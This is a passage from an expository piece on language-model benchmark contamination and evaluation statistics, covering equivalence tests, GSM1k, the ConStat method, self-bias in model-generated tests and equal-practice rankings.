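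With a correlation of 0.5, the margin shrinks from 3.5 points to 2.5. Asking each question several times and averaging the results also helps, because part of the noise comes from variation in the model's answers to the same question. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for these calculations, notes that one model's scores on two runs can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives a standard error of 4 points for a model with 50% accuracy on a test of 164 programming problems, and estimates that pairing and averaging can reduce the error of a comparison to 1 or 2 points.

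Generated tests often contain many variants of one question, which makes the simple formula underestimate the error. If a model misunderstands a template, it may fail all 50 variants, so 5,000 questions from 100 templates carry much less information than 5,000 separate ones. Miller found that on DROP, where many questions share a passage, the correct standard error was three times the naive one. The usual remedy is to treat each template and its variants as one unit when estimating the error. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does this with paraphrases. It also cites a finding that the standard errors from typical evaluation software are 40 to 60% too small, in which case a stated margin of 3.5 points should be 6 to 9.

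To show that two tests are equally hard, evaluators need an equivalence test. They decide in advance the largest difference they would tolerate, say 2 points, and then must show that the true difference is smaller. Usually, this requires the 90% confidence interval for the difference to lie entirely between −2 and +2. A noisy experiment fails such a test but would pass the checks in the retro-holdout study. Davinci-002's result would show equivalence only if evaluators tolerated a difference of more than 11 points.

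Meeting this standard takes many questions. At 80% accuracy, two unrelated tests need about 2,200 questions each before the interval is narrow enough to fit at all. They need almost 7,000 each for an 80% chance of passing when they are equally hard. A correlation of 0.5 between paired questions halves both numbers.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* combines equivalence limits with a comparison of two samples from the same model, which should show no difference. Evaluators could similarly generate a substitute test twice and compare the two versions. They could also deliberately train a model on the original test to see whether their method detects the contamination.

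### GSM1k: 1,205 new problems in the style of GSM8K

Workers for the data company Scale AI wrote GSM1k, a much larger substitute, by hand. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) describes how each worker saw three GSM8K problems and wrote a new one that needed a given number of steps. The workers were not allowed to use language models. A second group solved the problems without seeing the answers, and the team discarded any problem where the two answers differed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,375 passed all the reviews. These tended to have slightly larger answers than GSM8K's, so the team removed another 170 to match the two sets more closely. The project cost about $180,000, or roughly $150 for each problem in the final set.

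Nineteen people tried to find the one GSM1k problem in groups of five, where the rest came from GSM8K. They succeeded in 21.8% of 1,205 attempts, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. Fourteen people then solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes, averaging 4.07 from GSM8K and 4.36 from GSM1k. This suggests that the GSM1k problems are no harder, but with so few people, the true average could be about half a problem higher for GSM8K or a whole problem higher for GSM1k.

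Two language models that predate GSM8K also did about equally well on both sets. The result for one of them, GPT-2, means little because its largest version solved only 0.9% of GSM8K and 0.7% of GSM1k.

An early version of the paper reported drops of up to 13 points, but in the latest version the largest is 8. These are some of the results, with the gap under a second prompt that used different worked examples:

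| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Gap | Gap with the second prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% | 8.0 | 5.8 |
| Math-Shepherd (based on Mistral 7B) | 82.6% | 75.4% | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2% | 69.0% | 6.2 | 2.3 |
| Xwin-Math-7B | 55.2% | 49.2% | 6.0 | 3.3 |
| Llama 3 70B | 81.7% | 80.6% | 1.1 | −3.4 |
| Llama 2 70B | 55.2% | 54.4% | 0.8 | −1.3 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 92.9% | 0.2 | −1.2 |
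| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2% | 82.4% | −2.2 | −0.6 |

For a model that scores around 80%, the margin of error on each gap is about 3 points, so many of the individual gaps could be due to chance. The gaps also change with the prompt. Of the two small versions of Microsoft's Phi-3, one dropped by 4.0 points with the first prompt and 0.7 with the second, while the other dropped by 1.1 and then 3.5. DeepSeek's mathematics model solved 19% of GSM8K with the first prompt and 76% with the second, and its gap went from −3.1 to 6.4.

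Taken together, the results are more than noise. With the first prompt, 17 of the 63 models did significantly worse on GSM1k by a two-sided test at the 5% level, and two did significantly better. Chance would produce one or two in each direction. (The paper calls its p-values two-sided, but they match a one-sided test.)

Added difficulty doesn't explain the pattern well either. Xwin-Math-7B and Llama 2 70B had the same score on GSM8K, but Xwin-Math-7B lost 6.0 points on the new problems and Llama 2 70B lost 0.8. If the new problems were simply harder, two models with the same original score should have lost about the same amount. The gap between their losses was similar with the second prompt. Math-Shepherd and Llama 3 70B, which also had similar GSM8K scores, differed even more in how much they lost.

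Zhang and colleagues looked for signs that models had memorized GSM8K by measuring the probability each model assigned to the text of its problems. Models that assigned higher probabilities tended to have larger gaps between their scores on GSM8K and on the look-alike test, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest gaps, although it assigned the text a relatively low probability. Its developers had trained it with synthetic data about individual solution steps, which may have passed on the reasoning behind GSM8K's answers without the problems. The Llemma models had almost no gap, even though they assigned the text a high probability and their developers had found a few GSM8K examples in the training data. The team therefore thinks that some gaps come from training on similar problems, or from choosing the version of a model that did best on GSM8K.

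The leading models of the time had little or no gap. Perhaps their developers filtered the training data more carefully, or the models had seen GSM8K but could solve the new problems anyway. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, because Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family without signs of overfitting, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. If they are right, a small gap does not rule out contamination, though it can mean that the contamination did no harm.

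Haimes and colleagues applied some of their own checks to the 50 GSM1k problems that were public. BERT could tell them from GSM8K problems slightly but significantly more often than chance, and the embedding check also found a difference, so the 50 problems fail the retro-holdout standard. However, Zhang and colleagues later disclosed that an earlier list of 50 had mistakenly included some problems from an unfinished version of GSM1k, and Haimes and colleagues may have used that list. The two sets could also differ in style without differing in difficulty. For example, BERT could pick up on a brand name that makes a problem no harder to solve.

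### ConStat: estimating the expected gap

The comparison of Xwin-Math-7B with Llama 2 70B uses one model to show what gap to expect from another. ConStat, the method of Dekoninck and colleagues, does this systematically with a group of reference models:

1. Test the reference models on the original and the substitute. The researchers used 20 open models from well-known developers, plus an imaginary one that guesses.
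2. Sort the scores on each test separately, then pair the lowest with the lowest, the second-lowest with the second-lowest, and so on. Pairing by rank makes the method less sensitive to random variation in a single model's scores.
3. Draw a smooth curve through the pairs. It converts any score on the substitute into the score to expect on the original.
4. Test the suspect on both, and subtract its expected score on the original from its actual one.
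5. Repeat the calculation many times with randomly redrawn reference models and questions. The spread of the results shows whether the difference could be chance.

Suppose three reference models score 60, 70 and 80 on the original and 55, 66 and 77 on the substitute, while the suspect scores 82 and 70. The reference scores lie on a straight line:

> substitute score = 1.1 × original score − 11

The suspect model scored 82 on the original, so the line predicts a score of 79.2 on the substitute. The model scored 70, which is 9.2 points lower. The trend among the reference models therefore accounts for only 2.8 points of its 12-point gap.

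ConStat uses the line in the other direction, to predict the original score from the substitute score. A model that scores 70 on the substitute should score (70 + 11) / 1.1 = 73.6 on the original, and the suspect model scored 82, which is 8.4 points higher. This is the better estimate of exposure gain because it starts from the score that exposure is less likely to have inflated. It also avoids extending the line beyond the reference models, none of which scored as high as 82 on the original. With 1,000 questions per test, the 8.4 points have a margin of error of about 3.5, and in practice the uncertainty of the curve would add to that.

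To validate ConStat, Dekoninck and colleagues trained two small models on benchmark questions in 70 different ways and kept the 61 versions that trained normally. They trained on only half of each benchmark so that they could measure the true score inflation by comparing the two halves. With newly written questions as the substitute, ConStat detected 98% of the contaminated models. The best of the older methods, which look for traces of the test items themselves, detected 71%, even with help that would not be available in practice.

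ConStat's estimates of the inflation were also close to the true values, though usually too high. Among the 18 models trained on GSM8K, it overestimated the inflation in 17, and the average error was 3.6 points. One possible reason for the overestimates is that training on half of GSM8K also helped with the other half, as it did on MuSR, so comparing the halves missed part of the gain. Another is that the substitute questions differed from GSM8K in a way that affected these models more than the reference models. In the one case that ConStat failed to detect, the true inflation was about 6 points and the estimate was 2.

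The results also depend on the substitute. With questions written by GPT-4 Turbo, ConStat estimated that exposure to GSM8K had raised Mistral 7B's score by 8.3 points, but found no significant effect of this kind for Phi-2. On the human-written GSM1k, Mistral 7B scored 2.7 points lower than on GSM8K, which is within the margin of error, and Phi-2 scored 6.3 points lower, which is significant.

### When the reference models are contaminated too

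ConStat measures inflation relative to the reference models. If they have also seen the original, it will treat part of the suspect's gain from exposure as normal. In the example, if exposure had added 5 points to each reference model's score on the original, their clean scores would have been 55, 65 and 75. The correct line would then predict that the suspect scores 68.6 on the original, instead of 73.6, and the true inflation would be 13.4 points instead of 8.4. If the suspect had gained no more from exposure than the reference models, ConStat would find no inflation.

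Dekoninck and colleagues argue that contaminated reference models only make the method more cautious. That is true if contamination raised all their scores by about the same amount, but uneven gains can distort the curve. If exposure had raised only the strongest reference model's score, from 80 to 92, the best-fitting straight line would be steeper and would predict 58 on the original for a model that scores 55 on the substitute. A clean model that scores 55 on the substitute and 60 on the original, as the first reference model did, would then seem inflated by 2 points.

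As a partial safeguard, the researchers tested each reference model against the others. Using newly written questions, they found significant signs of inflated scores in three of the models on at least one benchmark. They removed Mistral 7B but kept Llama 3 70B and Llama 2 70B to avoid making false accusations more likely. This check can find a model that stands out from the group, but it can't detect a gain that the whole group shares, which is quite possible for an old benchmark like GSM8K.

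Reference models also can't correct for a difference between benchmarks that affects only the suspect model. When the researchers used MathQA, a separate mathematics benchmark, as the comparison, Phi-2's GSM8K score appeared to be inflated by 36 points. They doubt that this is contamination in the ordinary sense. A model can write out its reasoning on GSM8K, but in their setup it had to choose an option immediately on MathQA. They suspect that Phi-2, a small model trained to reason in steps, depended on writing out its reasoning more than the other models did.

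A small gap can be just as misleading. In one validation run, the researchers trained a Llama 2 model on reworded GSM8K problems, which inflated its score on the originals by about 50 points. Newly written questions gave an estimate of 56 points for this inflation. The estimate was −7 when reworded problems were the substitute, because training had also raised the model's score on the rewordings.

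## Whom a generated test favours

Scores from reference models can show how much harder a substitute is for models in general, but not whether it favours a particular model. It is most likely to favour the model that wrote the questions. If that model gains 5 points on the original test from having seen it and 5 points on the substitute from having written it, the gap between its two scores is zero and it looks uncontaminated.

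### How much a model gains from writing the test

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Silencer*, had seven language models each write tests of mathematics and language understanding, then gave every test to all seven. Because the tests differed in difficulty, the researchers divided each model's score by the average score of a group of reference models:

> self-bias = relative score on the test the model wrote − relative score on a human-written test

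Self-bias averaged 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. If the reference models average 70%, those are advantages of about 7 and 4 percentage points.

The researchers then let each model do only one part of the work. A model gained 0.021 in mathematics when it only reworded human questions, 0.025 when it chose the questions but OpenAI's o3-mini reworded and answered them, and 0.092 when it wrote the answer key for human questions. The gains ranked in the same order in language understanding. A model that makes a mistake while writing the key tends to repeat it while taking the test, and gets a point for it. By o3-mini's judgement, about 12% of the answers in the generated mathematics tests were wrong.

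So the advantage to the model that writes a test should depend heavily on where the answers come from. It gains little when a template computes them by formula, but it can get the full advantage when it writes both the new questions and their answers.

The measurement understates the author's advantage for any model that gained from earlier exposure to the human-written tests, because the formula subtracts that gain from the advantage. Those tests were MATH and MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), both public, and Yuan and colleagues attribute some models' poor relative scores on the generated tests to contamination of the public ones.

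An advantage of 4 points is enough to reorder models of similar strength. Suppose models A, B and C would score 78, 76 and 75 on a neutral test:

| Model | Neutral test | C writes the whole test | A, B and C each write a third |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 78 | 78 | 79.3 |
| B | 76 | 76 | 77.3 |
| C | 75 | 79 | 76.3 |

C moves from last to first on the test it wrote. Splitting the writing among the three models restores their correct order. But model D, which wrote none of the questions and should score 77, then ranks below B, which should score 76.

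### Where the advantage appears and where it doesn't

*When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) found that a model's advantage on a test it generated depends on its proficiency in the test's language. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 wrote texts in Bemba, Aymara and two other languages with little training data, and all three translated them into English. An independent program scored the translations. Each model ranked 0.09 to 0.24 places higher on its own texts than on the other two models' texts. When the model that wrote the texts also scored the translations, the advantage grew to between 0.26 and 0.55 places, and every model came first on its own benchmark.

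The bias mostly disappeared when the source texts were in English. Xu and colleagues think this is because all three models write varied English but reuse a few patterns in Bemba or Aymara. In those two languages, 22% of Gemini's texts repeated the same phrases, and each model translated its own repetitive texts better than its competitors did. Using only the most varied quarter of the texts reduced the bias.

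They also found that a model's translations scored better when the model had written each source text together with its reference translation. The model seems to have avoided sentences it couldn't translate. A generator that writes questions and answers together may likewise avoid questions it would answer badly, and no check of the answer key would detect this.

Other studies have found little or no family advantage. *DevBench* (2026), a code generation benchmark, compared 684 candidate tasks from each of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3. After adjusting statistically for the strength of each evaluated model and the difficulty of each generator's tasks, it found no significant advantage for models from the generator's family. *BenchBench* (2026) reports family effects that are measurable but usually modest.

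Measuring whether a test favours the model that wrote it requires allowing for both the strength of the models and the difficulty of the questions. Suppose a model scores 70 on questions it wrote and 60 on questions other models wrote. If the other models score 65 and 55 on the same two sets, its own questions were just easier. Comparing models on a single test accounts for difficulty but not for strength. *From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol* (2026) reports that none of four model families came top on a test it had written, and counts this as evidence against bias. But a weak family could have a large advantage on its own test and still finish behind a strong one.

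*DynamicMCPBench* (2026), which tests agents on live software tools, is a real case of the three-model problem. On average, models scored only 0.5 points higher on tasks written by models from their own family. But glm-5.1 scored 71.9 on its own family's tasks and 46.4 on the rest. Its overall score was 50.3, which implies that its family wrote only about 15% of the tasks it faced. Even so, those tasks moved it from level with the third-placed model to clearly ahead. Two other models scored almost 20 points lower on their own family's tasks, so some of these differences probably come from how hard each family's tasks were. Removing every model's own-family tasks barely changed the overall ranking.

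### Mixing authors, and filtering against one

The simplest correction is to use several generators. Yuan and colleagues first tried to fix the individual questions by having the models pool their lists of topics, reword each other's questions and revise their answer keys after seeing the other models' answers. In mathematics, this lowered self-bias only from 0.12 to 0.10. Combining the different models' tests lowered it to 0.022, and giving more weight to the tests that agreed best with the combined test lowered it to 0.014. The correlation with scores on the human-written test rose from 0.79 to 0.94, using about 30% more tokens.

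Much of that improvement is dilution, because a model that wrote a fifth of the questions has its advantage on only a fifth of the test. The remaining bias was 0.031 when three models wrote the questions and 0.008 when seven did. Individual questions may still favour the models that wrote them, and models that wrote none, like D in the example, are still at a slight disadvantage.

Evaluators can also regenerate the test with a different model. *RankJudge* (2026), a benchmark of how well models judge conversations, replaced GPT-5.5 with Claude Opus 4.7 as the generator and gave both versions to the same 21 models. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.917, which rose to 0.979 when the two generators were excluded. The bias seems to have affected almost only the model that wrote the conversations. If that holds for other benchmarks, their makers could leave the generator out of the ranking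 and trust the rest, though models related to the generator would need a separate check.

*SOMA* (2026), a benchmark of questions about videos of people's movements, limits its generator, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to filling in fixed templates. Rules derive both the right and wrong options from existing annotations of the videos, which should remove most of the answer-key advantage. *SOMA* also tested four models, including Gemini, on the questions without the video, and discarded any question that Gemini and at least one other model got right.

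That filter removes questions answerable by guesswork, but it can also bias the test against the models used for filtering. Suppose models A and B, neither of which wrote the test, each answer 800 of 1,000 questions correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. The designer discards half of the questions that A got right. Of the 600 that remain, A still gets 400, or 67%, while B gets about 80%. SOMA filtered on answers given without the video, so the effect there should be smaller, but SOMA did not measure it. Filtering TruthfulQA against GPT-3 created a stronger version of the problem. Filtering with a panel of models that will not be ranked avoids the direct penalty.

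### SHELF: is machine-written text itself a bias?

Generating a test with many language models doesn't help if machine-written text of any kind suits some models better than others. *SHELF* (Bommarito, 2026) discusses this problem for a collection of 62,899 documents written by 25 language models. The benchmark tests how well software can sort and find library documents by subject, genre and other features. Most of the systems it compares are encoders, which produce embeddings.

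Earlier research found that neural search systems rank machine-written text above equivalent human text, an effect called source bias. Every SHELF document is machine-written, so none is ranked against a human-written one, but the encoders may still differ in how well they handle such text. Bommarito acknowledges that using several machine authors neither measures nor removes this bias.

As an outside check, Bommarito ranked 24 encoders and simpler word-counting methods by how well they classify subjects in SHELF and in two human-written collections: passages from Project Gutenberg, a free online library, and LCSHBench, a set of library catalogue records.

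| Collections compared | Rank correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| SHELF and Gutenberg | 0.870 | 0.61 to 0.98 |
| SHELF and LCSHBench | 0.765 | 0.43 to 0.96 |
| Gutenberg and LCSHBench | 0.958 | 0.86 to 0.99 |

The human-written collections agree with each other better than either does with SHELF. This would be expected if machine-written text favoured certain models, but the intervals overlap too much to establish it. Three very weak models also raise the agreement, since they score near the bottom on almost any test. Without them, the correlation with LCSHBench drops to 0.655. Someone choosing between a good encoder and a poor one could probably rely on SHELF, but a careful evaluator choosing between two good ones would want a test on real records.

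The scores themselves do not transfer from SHELF to the other two test sets. A simple classifier based on word counts scored 0.88 out of 1 on SHELF, but only 0.51 on Gutenberg and 0.56 on LCSHBench. One likely reason is that SHELF's documents name their own subject about three times as often as Gutenberg passages of the same length do.

Bommarito also had four language models classify the documents and found no consistent advantage on text written by models from their own family. They scored between 5.3 points worse and 2.7 points better on such text. The correct subjects came from the instructions given to the writing models, not from those models' answers, so this test lacked the largest source of self-bias in Yuan and colleagues' experiment.

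### Human scores belong to the original

Many benchmarks report a human score, which readers use to judge whether a model has reached human level. That score applies only to the original questions, not to a generated substitute. The human score on CondaQA's original questions is about 8 points above GPT-4o's score on the generated version, but if the generated questions are easier for people too, the true gap is larger.

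Small changes are enough to cause trouble, as with the medical exam question whose versions differed by 30 points.

Competition medals are even more closely tied to the data. MLE-bench could keep Kaggle's medal thresholds because its developers rewrote only the descriptions. If they had also replaced the tables, the thresholds would no longer apply. In the earlier example of the failing machine, if a medal requires 88% accuracy, nobody can win one on the smoothed copy, where the best possible score is 85%. On the sharpened copy, an agent that finds the obvious rule scores 100% and beats every human entrant.

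New human results are the direct remedy, but they are expensive, and SHELF, for example, has none. In data competitions, human entries are programs, so evaluators can approximate new results more cheaply by running published entries on the new table and using their scores to reset the medal thresholds. These thresholds would probably be somewhat too low, because the published entries are not a random sample and entrants tuned them to the original table. Kaggle's Playground competitions avoid the problem because people compete on the synthetic table from the start.

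### Recognition or expertise?

Hiding a table's column names stops a model from recognising the table, but it also removes information that any competent analyst would use, so it is unclear whether the test is fair.

If a test is meant to measure how well a model learns from the rows it is given, one can argue that the model should get no help from prior knowledge. Logistic regression gets no help from the word "education", so comparing it with a language model is fair only if the language model gets none either. Knowledge of a field is also hard to separate from knowledge of its famous datasets. A model that expects income to rise with education may have learned this from economics textbooks or from thousands of copies of the Adult table.

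The opposing argument is that analysts work with tables that have column names, and that using those names is part of the skill, such as knowing that a negative age must be an error. Without names, the test measures a handicap that the model will never have in use. Results from Bordt and colleagues partly support this argument. Removing column names lowered GPT-4's performance at least as much on the unfamiliar ACS Income table as on the well-known Adult table, so lost recall can't explain the drop.

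SHELF includes a useful control for the same problem in text. Deleting the words that gave away each document's labels lowered the average score by 3.4 points, while deleting the same number of random words instead made almost no difference. But some of the telltale words belong there, since a document about birds should mention birds. When Bommarito told the writing models to avoid such words, the share of assigned topics that the documents covered fell by 11.7 points, according to a judge that did not know which instruction each document came from.

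The second side has the better case for most practical claims. To find out how useful a model will be on a company's private tables, evaluators should change whatever identifies the dataset but keep what the columns mean, for example by renaming `petal_length` to "Length of Petal". Unnamed columns are suited to testing the narrower ability to learn from examples, and a low score on them is weak evidence that a model is a bad analyst. If evaluators compare the model with people, they should give the people the same unnamed columns.

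### Small groups in the data

A synthetic substitute can also be unfair to the people its rows describe. If a hospital tests whether a model works for patients from a small minority, using test data from a generator trained mostly on data from the majority may produce the wrong result.

Yet the case for synthetic tests is also strongest for small groups. If a real test contains 50 people from some group and the model is right about 80% of them, the 95% margin of error is about 11 points either way, too wide to tell a good model from a poor one. *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* (van Breugel, Seedat and colleagues, 2023) proposes generating large synthetic test sets for such groups. A generator can use what the group has in common with everyone else, which an estimate from the group's 50 rows alone ignores. In the paper's experiments, the synthetic tests estimated performance on minority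 groups better than the real test rows alone did, and their uncertainty intervals contained the true value more often than those of existing methods.

A generated test can mislead if the group differs from everyone else in a way that affects the model's accuracy. Suppose the model is right about 85% of the majority but only 70% of the group. If half of the group's synthetic rows follow the majority's pattern, the test will show 77.5% accuracy for the group. With 5,000 rows, the stated margin of error is only about 1 point, even though the result is 7.5 points too high. The small real sample would have had a wider margin that reflected its uncertainty.

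More recent evidence from generated text indirectly supports this. All the texts that Xu and colleagues' three models wrote in Bemba and Aymara had a less varied vocabulary than human writing in those languages. A test built from these texts would represent Bemba and Aymara speakers with a narrower range of language than they use, and its bias towards the model that wrote it would also be greatest in those languages.

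Evaluators can guard against this by setting aside some of the group's real rows before fitting the generator, and by fitting several generators and comparing the resulting estimates. With 50 people, neither check will be very sensitive. Evaluators can also publish the real estimate, with its wide margin of error, next to the synthetic one, which takes almost no extra work.

### Equal practice before the test

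All of these remedies change the test, but the computer scientist Moritz Hardt and several colleagues have developed a rival approach that changes the models. Hardt considers benchmarks broken but fixable, according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). The approach starts from the equal training that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used to compare older and newer models.

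Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tried this on 61 open models and 24 benchmarks. For each benchmark, they trained every model on the training questions for five passes at each of three learning rates, kept the version that did best on a separate validation set, and gave that version the test. To save computation, they adjusted only a small number of parameters added to each model.

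They measured how well two benchmarks agree with Kendall's τ:

> τ = share of model pairs in the same order on both benchmarks − share in opposite orders

Without practice, τ averaged 0.52, which means two benchmarks put about 76% of the pairs of models in the same order. With practice, τ averaged 0.76, and the share rose to about 88%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. For the two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA, τ rose from 0.55 to 0.84.

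The new rankings could agree and still be wrong. After practice, a single underlying factor accounted for 86% of the variation in scores, up from 70%, and models that used more computation in their first stage of training tended to score higher on it. Practice may reveal general ability, or it may hide real differences in what developers taught their models. One result favours the first reading. Among models not yet trained to follow instructions, how well they predicted recent ordinary text before practice was a good guide to their ranking afterwards, so practice can hardly have created that order.

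The approach may also improve developers' incentives. *Leaderboard Incentives* treats a benchmark as a game between developers and proves that current benchmarks have no Nash equilibrium, a state in which no developer could do better by changing only its own strategy. Under mild conditions, equal practice produces exactly one equilibrium, which ranks models by their underlying quality. Developers gain less from preparing specially for a test if every competitor will get the same preparation anyway.

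### Practice without practice questions

Many newer benchmarks have no training questions, and the choice of substitute training data can change a model's score. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, trained one small model separately on 1,000 examples from each of several reasoning datasets. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, varied by more than 16 points depending on the training dataset.

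Their alternative trains the model on the test's own questions but provides the answer to only one. The model first practises on that solved example to learn the format. It then answers each test question many times, and the training rewards responses that match its most common answer. Changing the solved example moved the MATH500 score by less than 1 point.

Wang and Heckel applied this to a Qwen mathematics model with 7 billion parameters and to versions of it that other teams had trained further to reason. On published scores, these versions led the original by an average of 27 points. After equal practice, the lead almost disappeared, though one version trained on the output of the stronger model DeepSeek-R1 kept its advantage.

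Practising on the test's questions looks like another form of contamination. To check, the researchers let models practise on half of MATH500 and then tested them on both halves. The scores were nearly the same, which rules out much memorisation during practice but not during a base model's original training. If the base model had already seen a problem then, practice could make it better at recalling the answer.

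### What practice cannot equalise

Equal practice doesn't erase the answers a model has memorised. Suppose two models would both score 70% on 1,000 questions after practice, but one has also memorised the answers to 50 questions it would otherwise miss. That model will score 75%, while the other scores 70%. Testing both on new questions would remove that advantage.

The reverse is true of gains that come from learning a benchmark's patterns. New questions of the same kind would not remove a gain like Olmo 3's on the unseen half of MuSR, but giving a clean model the same practice should let it catch up. The two remedies therefore work better together, with practice on one set of generated questions and a test on another. Generating questions would also provide training material for benchmarks that have none.

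A shared practice set could also reduce the part of an author's advantage that comes from familiar wording. It would not help with a faulty answer key. If the author's mistakes also appear in the practice answers, the other models may learn to repeat them, and the ranking would become more even because more models give the same wrong answers.

Outsiders also can't apply the method to every model. Some companies don't let customers train their models, or allow it only in limited ways, and the largest model in the 61-model comparison had 14 billion parameters. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt also stress that they measure potential, meaning what a model can do after adaptation. A hospital that plans to train a model on its own records needs that measure, but one that will use the model as delivered needs its score without extra training, including any advantage the developer's preparation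 gave it.
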